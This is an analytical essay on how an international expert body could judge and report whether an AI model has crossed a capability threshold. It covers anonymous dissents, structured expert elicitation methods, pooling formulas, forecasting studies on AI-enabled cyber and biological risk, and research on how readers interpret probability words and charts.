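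These large effects come from very few dissents, and the study reports their size inconsistently (tenfold in one place and fourteenfold in another for true dissents). They also do not prove that governments applied pressure, since a lawyer trained in the United States may sincerely read trade law as the US government does. For an AI treaty, the safest conclusion is that the reasons in a dissent from the developer's home state deserve a closer look, whatever the motive. The study also found that rulings were 29% more favourable to the defending country when one of its nationals chaired the three-person panel, which is a good reason not to let the home state's nominee chair the group making a finding.

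Anonymity is supposed to protect dissenters from their governments, but it did not do so reliably at the WTO. In 2019, one of three Appellate Body members dissented in a case China brought against the United States. The dissenter sided with the US, and observers guessed that it was the American member. Pauwelyn and Pelc tested the guess by comparing short strings of words and letters in the dissent with those in each member's other writing, which any government with a competent analyst could also do. Four of their five tests pointed clearly to the American, Thomas Graham, and the fifth was uncertain but ranked him first.

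The case also shows that a dissent can help a government that lost. At the meeting after the ruling, the US referred to the dissent nearly 30 times and cited almost all of it. China replied that the majority opinion was still the ruling. The dissenter had wanted the text to have influence, and a passage in the blog post *Separate Opinion in Today's Appellate Body Report* (2019) asks future panels to take separate opinions into account. The post also favors printing the dissenter's name, partly because readers can sometimes work it out.

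Often they would not even need to analyse the text. Suppose one member of an expert body dissents, and the home state's nominee is ten times as likely to be the dissenter as any other single member (an invented figure). In a body of n members, the chance that the nominee wrote the dissent is

10 / (10 + n − 1).

That is 83% in a body of three, 63% in a body of seven and 34% in a body of twenty. Anonymity therefore protects people much better in a larger body, and it gives the least protection to a person whom everyone already suspects. It can also harm a nominee whom readers wrongly blame for somebody else's dissent.

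Signed dissents avoid that mistake and let readers check the dissenter's interests. They are a reasonable choice if governments have little power over the signer. *Can Judicial Norms Protect Against Political Pressure?* draws on Dunoff and Pollack's argument that international courts face a three-way trade-off, in which judges' independence will suffer if states can both hold them to account through reappointment and see how each judge voted. The study suggests that longer terms without reappointment would ease the pressure on judges. This would help AI experts less than career judges, because an expert may return to a government laboratory or a company that depends on government contracts.

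For state-nominated experts, anonymous dissent with full reasons seems the better starting point, because other scientists can test the reasons without knowing who wrote them. Dissenters would still face some risk of being identified. The body's staff could reduce this risk by putting all minority views into the same house style, which should make text analysis harder. The dissenters would need to approve the final wording so that staff could not change the argument.

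Since anonymity also hides conflicts of interest, the body would have to address them before discussion starts. UNEP's rules for the ozone panel are a good model. Members disclose their interests every year and serve as individuals who accept no instructions from governments or companies. They may withhold details for reasons such as national security or commercial secrecy, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on the topic. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict. Applied to AI, these rules would exclude an expert who could not reveal a contract with the developer, but not one who had publicly said that fears about the model were exaggerated. Neither these rules nor signed opinions would reveal that a government had privately instructed an expert.

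### A specimen minority view

In the earlier invented case of a model that may be able to break into a well-defended company network, two of the seven experts disagreed with the rest. They could write the following, which adds more invented details.

> Two of the seven members do not support the conclusion that the model has probably crossed the threshold. They put the probability at 40% and 50%. They accept that the model broke into the practice networks in 21 of 60 attempts, but dispute that this shows it could break into a well-defended company network. No security staff were watching the practice networks, and in 16 of the 21 successful attempts the model triggered alerts that such staff would normally investigate. Both members would change their minds if the model succeeded in at least 5 of 20 attempts against a network with a live security team that did not know when the attacks would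 come. If it failed in all 20, both would put the probability below 20%. The test would take about two weeks and require access to the model without its safeguards.

This specimen names no one, but it includes a test that could settle the disagreement, so a government can see exactly what to ask for next. The two notes from Ireland's nominee in the 2024 AI safety report gave a name and a country but no such test. When members say in advance which result would resolve their objection, a tactical dissent is also harder to sustain, because a member who keeps objecting after the model passes has to explain why.

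The body should check that the proposed test could separate the two views. If a live security team makes no difference and the model still succeeds in 35% of attempts, it has about an 88% chance of at least five successes in 20 attempts. If the team cuts the success rate to 5%, that chance falls to about 0.3%. A test that required 15 successes would look just as scientific but would not separate the views, because even a model with a 35% success rate would almost never pass it. The majority should therefore be allowed to reply to the proposed test before publication, and the report should print the reply beside the dissent.

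## How are experts' probabilities elicited and combined?

The two dissenters in the specimen put the probability of a crossing at 40% and 50%. When asked for such numbers, people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, follow confident colleagues and sometimes misread the question. Structured elicitation is designed to limit these errors. An early form is the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer alone and give written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put the usual length of a three-round study at three to four months, which is too long for an expert body with a deadline of weeks.

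### IDEA: discuss together, answer alone

IDEA, a faster variant of Delphi, stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. An AI expert body could use it to estimate how often a model would break into a company network while a live security team is watching.

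In the first step, each expert studies the same evidence alone. The expert then gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the truth lies between the two ends. One member might answer 10%, 40%, 20% and a 70% chance. Another might give a range with a 95% chance, so the staff rescale all the ranges to a common level before comparing them. At 90%, the member's range becomes

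lower end = 20 − (20 − 10) × 90/70 ≈ 7%

upper end = 20 + (40 − 20) × 90/70 ≈ 46%.

The facilitator then shows everyone the answers, usually without names. The members discuss why the answers differ, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards each member privately gives a second set of answers, and the staff combine these using a formula.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried IDEA on an AI question in a two-hour workshop. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create malware with a language model's help. The experts had to assume that the hardest problem the model could solve was a particular task from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The researchers told them that the group's chance of success without a model was 25%.

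On the easiest task, one expert first answered 75%, while the other six gave between 25% and 35%. After five minutes of discussion, that expert changed the answer to 30%. The discussion may have corrected a misreading of the question, or the expert may have given in to the group. An expert body should therefore publish both rounds of answers, with a reason for every large change.

### The Sheffield framework: what would an outsider believe?

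The Sheffield framework (SHELF), developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, relies on the group of experts to produce a single answer. Gosling (2018) describes a facilitated group whose members share information and reach a consensus.

The experts first make their judgements privately. They can give quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts, or use the "roulette" method, in which they place chips in columns to show where they think the answer lies. The facilitator then displays the results, and the group discusses the differences.

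The facilitator then asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) makes this imaginary observer central to the group's judgement. The group agrees on a few probabilities, and the facilitator fits a curve to them and tells the group what the curve implies. If the members find an implication unreasonable, they adjust the curve.

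An expert who puts the probability at 5% can honestly agree that an observer who found both sides credible would put it higher. Members can therefore agree more easily than if they had to change their own minds, much as in the "deliberative acceptance" that Beatty and Moore proposed.

SHELF still depends on good faith. A panel member who wants to protect a company at home can claim that any rational observer would share their view, and nobody can check this because the observer is hypothetical. The final curve also doesn't show who disagreed, so a treaty body that used this method would need to publish the private judgements beside it. The developers' SHELF website suggests that an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully can run a competent session, but this is less plausible when rival states have nominated the experts.

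### Cooke's classical model: score the experts first

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do better on questions with known answers. These calibration questions come from the experts' own field, and the experts respond without looking up the answers. The method combines each expert's calibration and information scores into a weight (Hanea and Nane, *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*).

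For every question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the first number, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in the first, second, third and fourth intervals over many questions.

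Let pᵢ be these expected shares, sᵢ the shares actually observed, and N the number of questions. The gap between the two sets of shares is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where an empty interval adds zero. The calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2ND),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor explanation for the misses.

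An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For one question it is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that interval i takes up. The staff average this over all the questions and multiply it by C to get the expert's unscaled weight. They can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum, then scale the remaining weights to add up to 100%.

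In an invented example, two experts estimate the success rates of older AI models on 20 tests. For simplicity, the experts' ranges are equally informative on every test, and the plausible values run from 0% to 100%.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 5, 5, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.0009 |
| Typical 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 10%, 40%, 80% | 35%, 40%, 45% |
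| Information score | 0.13 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.13 | 0.0016 |
| Weight | 99% | 1% |

Expert B gives much narrower ranges than Expert A, but 9 of the 20 true values fall outside them, when only about two should. A gets nearly all the weight, even though B's information score is 13 times as high, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Does weighting by performance work?

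Cooke's method has an unusually large record. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies since 2006, in which 516 experts gave 6,508 answers to calibration questions. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 of these studies and found that performance weights did better in all but one.

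That comparison favors performance weighting because the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. When they set the weights with some of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting still scored better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. But it was less well calibrated than equal weighting, so its advantage came from narrower ranges. Cooke was also evaluating his own method.

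Luck also has a large effect on the weights. The 516 experts answered about 13 questions each. By design, the scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If two such experts gave equally narrow ranges, one would therefore get more than three times the weight of the other about a third of the time.

Performance weighting would also create a political problem for a treaty body, because it can give a state's nominee no weight on the basis of a dozen questions, and that state would probably dispute the questions. In the invented example, it would be reasonable to discount Expert B, who missed far too often. Smaller differences in score are weak grounds for giving an expert no weight, so an AI expert body would do better to publish the equally weighted result first, with the performance-weighted one beside it.

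### Three ways to average

Pooling formulas can give quite different answers from the same estimates. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of experts. The median is the middle estimate, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of experts is even. The log-odds mean converts each probability p into log-odds, averages these, and converts the result back:

L = average of ln(p / (1 − p)), pooled probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

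For experts at 5% and 80%, the log-odds are −2.94 and 1.39. Their average is −0.78, which converts back to about 31%.

| Experts' estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 80% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 31% |
| 40%, 50%, 80%, 80%, 85%, 85%, 90% | 73% | 80% | 76% |
| 0.01%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 60% | 80% | 22% |

The second row uses the seven estimates from the earlier company-network example. A state that acts at 75% would wait if the body reported the arithmetic mean and act if it reported either of the other two combined estimates. The body should therefore choose its formula before any member submits an estimate.

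The log-odds mean has an advantage for rare dangers, because changing a member's estimate from 0.1% to 1% moves it noticeably but barely moves the arithmetic mean. This sensitivity also makes it easy to manipulate. In the last row, one member pulls a panel that otherwise agrees on 80% down to 22%. A member who answered exactly 0% would force the result to zero.

This tactic has little effect on the median, but an honest expert who had noticed something the others missed would have little effect on it either. For a body of state-nominated experts, the median seems the safest headline number, provided every estimate appears beside it.

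None of these formulas accounts for experts who have separate evidence. Suppose two experts start from even odds and run independent tests, each of which alone raises the probability to 80%. Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of 94%, while all three averages stay at 80%. Averaging is more reasonable when the experts have all read the same few test reports, as they probably would in an AI expert body.

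### Why a pooled number needs the spread beside it

If one expert gives a probability of 5% and another gives 80%, averaging the probabilities gives 42.5%, and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 31%. Neither expert holds either view. Reporting a range of 5% to 80% can also mislead, because readers may assume that the experts consider the middle most likely. When the estimates form two clusters, a chart with one dot for each expert makes the split obvious.

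The malware pilot produced a split of this kind. Murray and colleagues divided the experts into two groups that discussed the tasks separately. For the second-hardest task, the study reports estimates from five experts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 40%, 55%, 60% | 32%, 35% |
| After discussion | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |

The mean of the final answers is 48%, but nobody gave an answer between 33% and 55%. Group A thought that a model able to solve the exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought the exercises were tidy puzzles, and so weak evidence of how well a model would handle the messier work of building real malware. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points before the discussion to 25 points afterwards, because each group had settled on its own argument. Five people are far too few for a general conclusion,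 but the case is a reason not to treat agreement within one discussion group as agreement among experts.

The split also affects what a government should do next. If five experts say 5% and five say 80% because they disagree about one assumption, testing that assumption could bring all ten close to one of those figures.

When a finding depends on several steps, the result also depends on whether staff average the experts' estimates before or after multiplying the steps together. Suppose a model must get into a network and then avoid detection. One expert puts the chances at 90% and 10%, and another at 10% and 90%, so both believe the whole attack has a 9% chance of success. If the staff average each step first, they get 50% for each step and 25% for the whole attack, nearly three times the risk that either expert believes in.

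*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines experts' estimates with a computer simulation that picks one expert at random, uses that expert's answers for every step, and repeats the process many times. This keeps each expert's answers together, so if the experts fall into two camps, the distribution of results can still show two peaks.

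### The ice-sheet elicitation

Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested in 2007 that the IPCC could ask experts for individual estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues collected such estimates from 22 specialists, using Cooke's method, in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019).

The specialists gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for changes in snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and the flow of ice into the sea for each of the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets. They answered for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, under a lower and a higher path of warming. Bamber and colleagues then combined the answers using performance weights.

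With warming of 5°C, the pooled median for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 51 cm, and the 95th percentile was 178 cm. Once the researchers added the other causes of sea-level rise, the 90% range included totals above 2 metres, which they recommended that planners take into account. For 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres. The estimates rose by roughly 15% when the researchers allowed for processes that tend to accelerate together, such as ice loss in both halves of Antarctica. An AI expert body that assessed a model's skills as if they were unrelated could underestimate the worst outcomes in the same way.

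The choice of weights may have had little effect on the middle of the distribution. Lorenz and Fritz pooled the experts' published answers with equal weights and got a median of 120 mm for 2050 under higher warming, close to the performance-weighted figure. This comparison doesn't show whether the weights affected the extremes, which matter more to a planner.

The main weakness of the exercise is that the calibration questions differ so much from the real ones. Scientists already knew the answers to the calibration questions, but nobody has watched an Antarctic ice sheet collapse. An expert who judges recent ice loss well may have no special insight into whether tall ice cliffs will fail in 2090. Even so, the study let planners see how likely the specialists thought an extreme sea-level rise was, and it contributed to the IPCC's low-confidence projection of 2021.

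### From AI test scores to probabilities of harm

Since the malware pilot, researchers have applied elicitation to whole cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate how each part of a risk changes at five levels of AI capability, each represented by a benchmark task. In the companion study on cybersecurity, Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine experts about a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The attack had ten elements, including the number of criminals who would try it, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.

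This took a lot of work. Each expert was asked for up to 50 sets of four numbers per round, and the researchers had to approach 43 specialists to find nine who would take part. Even though they skipped the stages at which attackers already had at least an 85% chance of success, they warn that a study like this takes weeks or months. An expert body with little time would have to ask about only the few steps on which its members really disagree.

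Some answers were also careless or inconsistent. One expert's estimate was a third of the stated figure for attacks without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored. The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts may therefore have been overconfident, although an expert who disagrees with the group and gives a narrow range could still be right. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than probabilities did.

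The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The written reasons are more useful for now because they show which assumption causes a disagreement. In the malware pilot, for example, experts asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once.

### How accurate are experts about AI?

AI experts have made large errors in both directions. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Both groups estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and the median expert put it at 0.3%.

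The researchers then asked how this would change if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median estimate rose to 1.5%. Most participants expected AI to match such a team only after 2030, but by April 2025, within months of the survey, the Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model did so.

A government that had read only the 0.3% would have used an outdated baseline, since by the experts' own reasoning the relevant figure was five times as high. Conditional estimates like these would suit a treaty body because governments could adopt the new figure as soon as a model met the condition, without waiting for another meeting. The same experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4%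 with protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

Experts do not always underestimate AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a controlled trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025. The percentages are the shares of novices who completed all three main tasks.

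| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only about four people succeeded with AI and about five without it, so the trial could not detect a small benefit from AI. But if the true success rate with AI had been 27%, so few successes would have been extremely unlikely, so the forecasters clearly expected too much. The trial tested mid-2025 models, and newer ones might help more.

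Parry and colleagues contrast this result with benchmark scores, which have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Experts may therefore expect models to pass tests later than they do, but overestimate how much a model that passes can help a beginner. An expert body would already have the test results, so its main risk would be overestimating this help. Raising every estimate to correct for past underestimates of progress could make its findings less accurate.

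The virologists' poor predictions are also a reason to include skilled forecasters, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. A body of only specialists could know a great deal about viruses and still misjudge how novices behave in a laboratory.

### Too few known answers

Cooke's method is attractive for AI because it would show which experts have good judgement, but it needs calibration questions that resemble the question to be decided under the treaty. There are plenty of past test scores, but very few cases in which anyone later established whether an AI model could cause a particular kind of serious harm in the real world. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 specialists, says that nobody can fully validate a model of catastrophic risk without the catastrophes it is meant to help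 prevent.

Old benchmark results are the easiest substitute. Staff could describe an older AI system, withhold its score, and ask each expert to predict it. Lorenz and Fritz used this approach to check panels of language models, each playing a different kind of expert. With two leading models, the panels' predictions were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average across three sets of hacking tests. Human experts could answer the same questions if they had not already seen the scores.

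Predicting benchmark scores accurately would prove only that an expert understands benchmarks. In the malware pilot, both groups accepted that the imagined model could solve the exercises but disagreed about what this meant for real crime, which an expert could misjudge even after predicting every score correctly.

Controlled trials can test forecasters on questions closer to the real one. Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters by accuracy on 12 questions about the Active Site trial after it had finished. The 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists among them. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. After they learned the trial's results, their median fell to 0.10%, and the median for everyone who answered again fell to 0.2%. Weighting by performance would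 have lowered the estimate without changing its order of magnitude. However, 12 questions about one trial are a narrow basis for judging forecasters, and few trials like this exist.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether a risk estimate is stable. If a small change in one doubtful assumption moves the result from 10% to 70%, governments should know that before they rely on it. An estimate that passes this check may still be wrong.

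Some researchers hope that language models can replace scarce experts. In the ransomware study, simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The language-model panels run by Lorenz and Fritz gave ranges that were too narrow, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, their errors were largest when the withheld system was better than every system they had been shown. A treaty body would often face that case, because the systems that worry governments are usually the newest and strongest.

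Jackson and colleagues also object that the estimates would come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. A panel built on a developer's own model would be a poor way to assess that developer's next one, and governments might reasonably reject its estimates. Language models could still help to find badly worded questions. In one test, simulated experts gave surprisingly low estimates of ransom payments. Lorenz and Fritz read their reasoning and found that most had averaged over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing. When the researchers specified that they meant only cases where the victim paid, much of the gap disappeared. An expert body could test its questions on such a panel before putting them to its members.

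The body could also build its own record of how well its members predict. Whenever it orders a further test, each member could privately predict the result before the test begins. A member who expects a model to fail against a live security team would have to say how often, and all members would be scored the same way. After a few years, these tests would give the body calibration questions on the kind of evidence it uses. Until then, weighting members equally is easier to defend, because nobody yet knows whose judgments deserve more weight.

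## How do readers respond to words, numbers and visible disagreement?

However an expert body combines its members' estimates, officials may not interpret the result as the experts meant it. Researchers test this by showing people the same information in different formats and comparing how well they understand the probability, how much they trust the people who gave it, and how willing they are to act on it. A format can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

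Most participants in these experiments were members of the public. The main exceptions are one study of policymakers at a climate conference and one of professional insurers. Nearly all the questions concerned climate or insurance, so applying the results to AI is an inference.

### Readers pull words towards 50%

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and, for each one, gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors had in mind, as well as the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the wording.

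One group saw only the words. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one. The table below merges the four groups into two, according to whether their text included numbers.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading without numbers | Median reading with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
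| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the terms appeared without numbers, the typical reader put both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" at 33%. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the definitions helped only slightly. Among readers who could open the table of definitions, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the IPCC's range.

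Part of this pull towards the middle may be mechanical, because someone who misjudges a term that means 90% to 100% can hardly err upwards. Double negatives probably don't explain the result. The researchers rewrote some sentences to get enough negative terms, which produced hard-to-follow statements such as "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent", but they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

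A much larger study, published by Budescu and his colleagues in 2014, found the same pattern in other countries. Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes its almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, the public read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the volunteers came from 24 countries, and the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

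Under an AI treaty, this kind of misreading could change a decision. Suppose the expert body writes that a model has "very likely" crossed a threshold, and a state will act only if the probability is at least 80%. An official who reads the phrase as 70% would advise waiting, although the experts meant at least 90%. Officials could also overestimate a remote danger. One who reads "very unlikely" as 33% might want to halt a model that the experts thought had less than a 10% chance of being dangerous. Officials who read such reports regularly may interpret these phrases better than the public does, but the Budescu studies tested only the public.

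### Printing the numbers helps, up to a point

In the Illinois experiment, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions when sentences had no range, and 41% still did when each sentence included one. Adding the ranges also reduced the share of people who put at least some of the terms in the wrong order, from 64% to 50%.

The international study compared readers who had the table of definitions with readers who saw each word and its range together. Showing the range beside the word doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms, Fordham University reports. It also made readings of the same term more similar across languages. That would be useful for a treaty, because findings have to keep their meaning when translated, and a figure such as "80%" doesn't need translating.

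Numbers also seem to help people whatever their politics. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that Americans' readings of the IPCC's probability words varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, but the benefit of adding numbers did not depend on either. This is encouraging for a treaty body whose readers would include the developer's home government and its rivals.

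Readers also respond to the width of a range. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw the narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. For "very likely", their ranges covered 11 percentage points, compared with 23 among people who saw the IPCC's full range. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend narrowing a range when the evidence allows it. But if an AI expert body with only a few tests wrote "80% to 85%", readers would probably believe it knew the probability that precisely.

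A body that has not yet adopted a scale could also choose better definitions. Budescu describes an attempt to base the boundaries on how people already use the words. Researchers derived them from American answers, then tested them on answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of readings agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. All three samples spoke English, so the boundaries might not suit other languages. Most readings still fell outside the new definitions, so the scale is a poor substitute for printing the number.

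None of this helps if readers can't tell what the probability refers to. The Illinois volunteers took "likely" to mean a higher probability when it described a vague event, the "most extreme" hot and cold nights, than when it described a 4-metre rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways too, so the vagueness may not be the cause. But if a capability threshold were as vague as "advanced cyber capabilities", readers would have to interpret both the threshold and the probability.

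### "Unlikely" can sound like an argument

Even when readers understand the probability, the wording can affect how united they think the experts are. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 people in the UK, comparing "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "there is a small probability". Participants took both kinds of phrase to mean a probability of roughly 15% to 25%, but the phrases drew their attention to different outcomes. Nearly everyone completed a sentence saying that a flood was "unlikely, because..." with a reason it would not happen. When the sentence said "there is a small possibility", most chose a reason it might.

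In one of the experiments, 481 people imagined a televised discussion among several climate scientists, one of whom said either that a temperature rise of 3°C was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. The participants had no information about what the other scientists believed. After reading "unlikely", 48% thought the speaker disagreed with the other scientists and 22% thought the speaker agreed. After reading "a small possibility", 22% thought the speaker disagreed and 47% thought the speaker agreed.

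A discussion programme might lead people to expect an argument, so the researchers also tried newspaper headlines and statements from the IPCC. In the IPCC version, 802 people estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with a single statement about warming.

| Wording | Scientists expected to agree, out of 100 | Readers who focused on the possibility that it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
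| There is a small probability that warming will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that warming will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

The effect was much weaker for forecasts about rainfall than about temperature, and it largely disappeared when the forecast was higher than readers expected. Juanchich and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether it extends to climate scientists and policymakers.

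They recommend positive phrases, partly because they want the public to see how far climate scientists agree. An AI expert body would instead want governments to see how much its members actually agree. If all its members thought a crossing improbable and it wrote "unlikely", some readers might suspect a split that did not exist. If the members were deeply divided and it wrote "a small probability", readers might assume they agreed. The body would do better to state the probability as a number and say separately how many members support it. The experiments did not test whether an explicit count removes the effect of the wording, though a count seems likely to reduce it.

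The effect on concern was less consistent. In the experiment with IPCC statements, readers were about equally worried whichever wording they saw. In another experiment, with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more worry than "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues also cite an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told there was "a small probability" of one. An expert body's choice of words could therefore nudge governments towards or away from action without any change in its estimate, which is another reason to agree on the wording before it knows the result.

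### How policymakers in Paris used a forecast

The best evidence on treaty negotiators comes from the 2015 Paris climate conference, COP21. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) interviewed 217 policymakers in person for *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. About half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

The interviewers first asked each policymaker how likely the world was to warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100 if countries kept their promises. They then showed the policymaker a possible path for global emissions and the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it. Finally, they asked for the four probabilities again, this time assuming that emissions followed that path.

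Each policymaker saw the predictions in one of three formats, chosen at random:

- a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the mean
- the same box, with a dot for each model whose prediction fell outside it
- the same box, with a dot for every model.

Policymakers moved towards the forecast, but not far. About 19% adopted it almost exactly, 61% moved in its direction, and 18% did not change any of their four probabilities. To measure the remaining gap, the researchers compared a policymaker's probabilities pᵢ with the models' shares qᵢ across the four ranges:

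distance = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)².

The distance is zero if the two match exactly, and about 1.41 if each puts all its probability on a different range. The average distance fell from 0.41 before policymakers saw the forecast to 0.32 afterwards, a drop of a little over a fifth.

Bosetti and colleagues are a little too strict in arguing that anyone without special knowledge of climate models should have adopted the forecast. Models can share the same mistakes, so the spread of 30 predictions is not necessarily a good guide to the probability. Some policymakers may also have ignored the instruction to take the emissions path as given, and answered with what they thought would really happen. But the negotiators ended up further from the forecast than the other policymakers, although both groups had started with similar beliefs. This may be because negotiators hesitate to give an answer that conflicts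 with their country's position. If so, the people who would negotiate over an AI finding may be among the hardest to persuade with evidence.

Showing every model helped somewhat. Policymakers who saw all 30 dots were more likely than those who saw only the box to move their probability for a given temperature range towards the forecast. Showing dots only for the outliers made no difference. The benefit of showing every model is promising but far from settled, because it appeared when the researchers checked only whether the answer for each temperature range had moved closer to the forecast, and was not statistically significant when they measured the overall distance from the forecast.

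The researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with 113 MBA students at a simulated climate negotiation in Rotterdam. The students had spent months preparing to play national delegates. They began with beliefs similar to the policymakers', moved further towards the forecast than the policymakers did, and responded similarly to all three formats.

The experiment did not test why the dots helped policymakers but not students. The students had less confidence in their first answers and no real national position to defend, so they may have accepted the forecast readily in any format, which would have left the dots less room to help. Policymakers rated all three formats about equally credible, and found the one with every dot only slightly more informative than the plain box. This does not fit well with another possible explanation, that experienced officials distrust a summary until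 they can see what is behind it. The contrast between the groups may also be partly chance, because the difference in how they responded to the dots reached the usual 5% level of significance in only one of four versions of the analysis.

This modestly supports giving an expert body a chart with one dot per member, but going from climate models to people is a big step. A government may well favour one expert over another, whereas it has no reason to favour one climate model. If five dots are near 80% and two are near 45%, a government that wants to wait can treat the two lower estimates as the sensible ones.

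A plain range might be no better than dots. Bosetti and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, *Seeing what you want to see*, which found that imprecise ranges encourage motivated thinking. Dots at least let other governments see that the optimistic reading belongs to a minority.

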